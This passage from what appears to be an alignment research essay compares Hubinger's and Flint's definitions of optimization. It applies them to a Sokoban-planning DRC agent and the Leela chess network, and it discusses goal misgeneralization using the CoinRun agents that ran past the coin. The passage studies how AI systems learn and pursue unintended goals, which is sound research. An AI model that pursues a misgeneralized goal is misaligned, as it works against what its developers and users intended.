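### Where the two definitions disagree

Hubinger's definition classifies a mechanism, so its answer stays the same from one level to the next. The answer under Flint's definition depends on the situations included:

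| System and situation | Internal search with an explicit objective | Robust pursuit of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DRC on unfiltered Boxoban levels | Borderline | Yes |
| DRC on zig-zag levels of 16 by 16 or larger | Borderline | No |
| Leela network alone against much weaker players | Probably not, if Jenner is right | Yes |
| Leela network alone against top engines | Probably not, if Jenner is right | No |
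| Leela engine against the same top engines | Yes, but programmed | Often |

The DRC runs the same planning process on both kinds of level, but on the larger zig-zags its planned routes fade before they connect. Someone who knew only that it contains a planner would have no reason to expect it to succeed at 15 by 15 but fail at 16 by 16. The Leela network, by contrast, may have no explicit objective, but a typical opponent would find it about as hard to stop as if it had one.

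The outcome-based definition is therefore more useful for predicting what a system will do in tested situations. The internal definition matters more in untested ones, because a planner might still pursue its objective where learned habits would fail. The DRC is only modest evidence for this. It plans routes on boards far larger than any it trained on, but the strength of its activations limits how far those routes extend.

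### Failing at a goal or pursuing the wrong one

A network can fail a test because it lacks the skill to reach the intended outcome or because it skillfully pursues a different one. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training had never distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end.

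An agent could behave this way without planning if it had only learned to keep moving right and avoid danger. Goal misgeneralization can therefore occur even in an agent that has no replaceable objective.

One way to tell whether a network lacks skill or has the wrong goal is to make it more capable. A network that lacked skill should then get closer to the intended outcome, while one with the wrong goal should reach the wrong outcome more reliably. The main Sokoban failures fit the first pattern. Multiplying some of the weights by 1.2 made the DRC solve zig-zag levels it had failed, and thinking steps let it avoid many of the pushes that make a level unsolvable.

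The early pushes are the most plausible sign of a wrong goal, since the agent might be trying to get boxes onto targets as soon as possible. But on the corridor levels, Bush and colleagues' agent gave up the immediate point once it had time to finish its plan. An agent with no goal beyond the immediate point would have taken it however long it waited. The endless swapping of two boxes on one target also looks like a lack of skill, because it serves no plausible goal.

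The agent's preference for the first route to connect comes closer to goal misgeneralization. This preference worked in training as a stand-in for "take the shortest route", but it led to the wrong choice when experimenters planted unusual routes. Even so, the error is only in the choice of route, and the agent still tries to put the box on the target.

The forgotten chess puzzles are harder to classify. When the network errs, it tends to choose quiet moves, and steering against that tendency recovers most of the missed solutions. A skeptic could argue that the network has learned to seek safety instead of a win, much as the CoinRun agents learned to seek the end of the level.

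However, if the network's goal is safety, it doesn't reliably achieve it. In these puzzles, it gives an average of 27 percent of the probability to moves that clearly lose. In the mate in two, its retreat saves the queen, but its own value head rates the resulting position as almost certainly lost. The late layers that favor caution also make the network much stronger over whole games. Its caution in these puzzles therefore looks more like a useful rule applied in the wrong place than the skilled pursuit of another goal.

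Complete games would be a better test than single moves. An experimenter could start the network from winning positions where it has to take some risk to win, against opponents of different strengths. If it kept reaching safe draws in games it could have won, that would suggest a competing goal. If its cautious moves led to losses as often as to draws, it more likely misjudged the risk.
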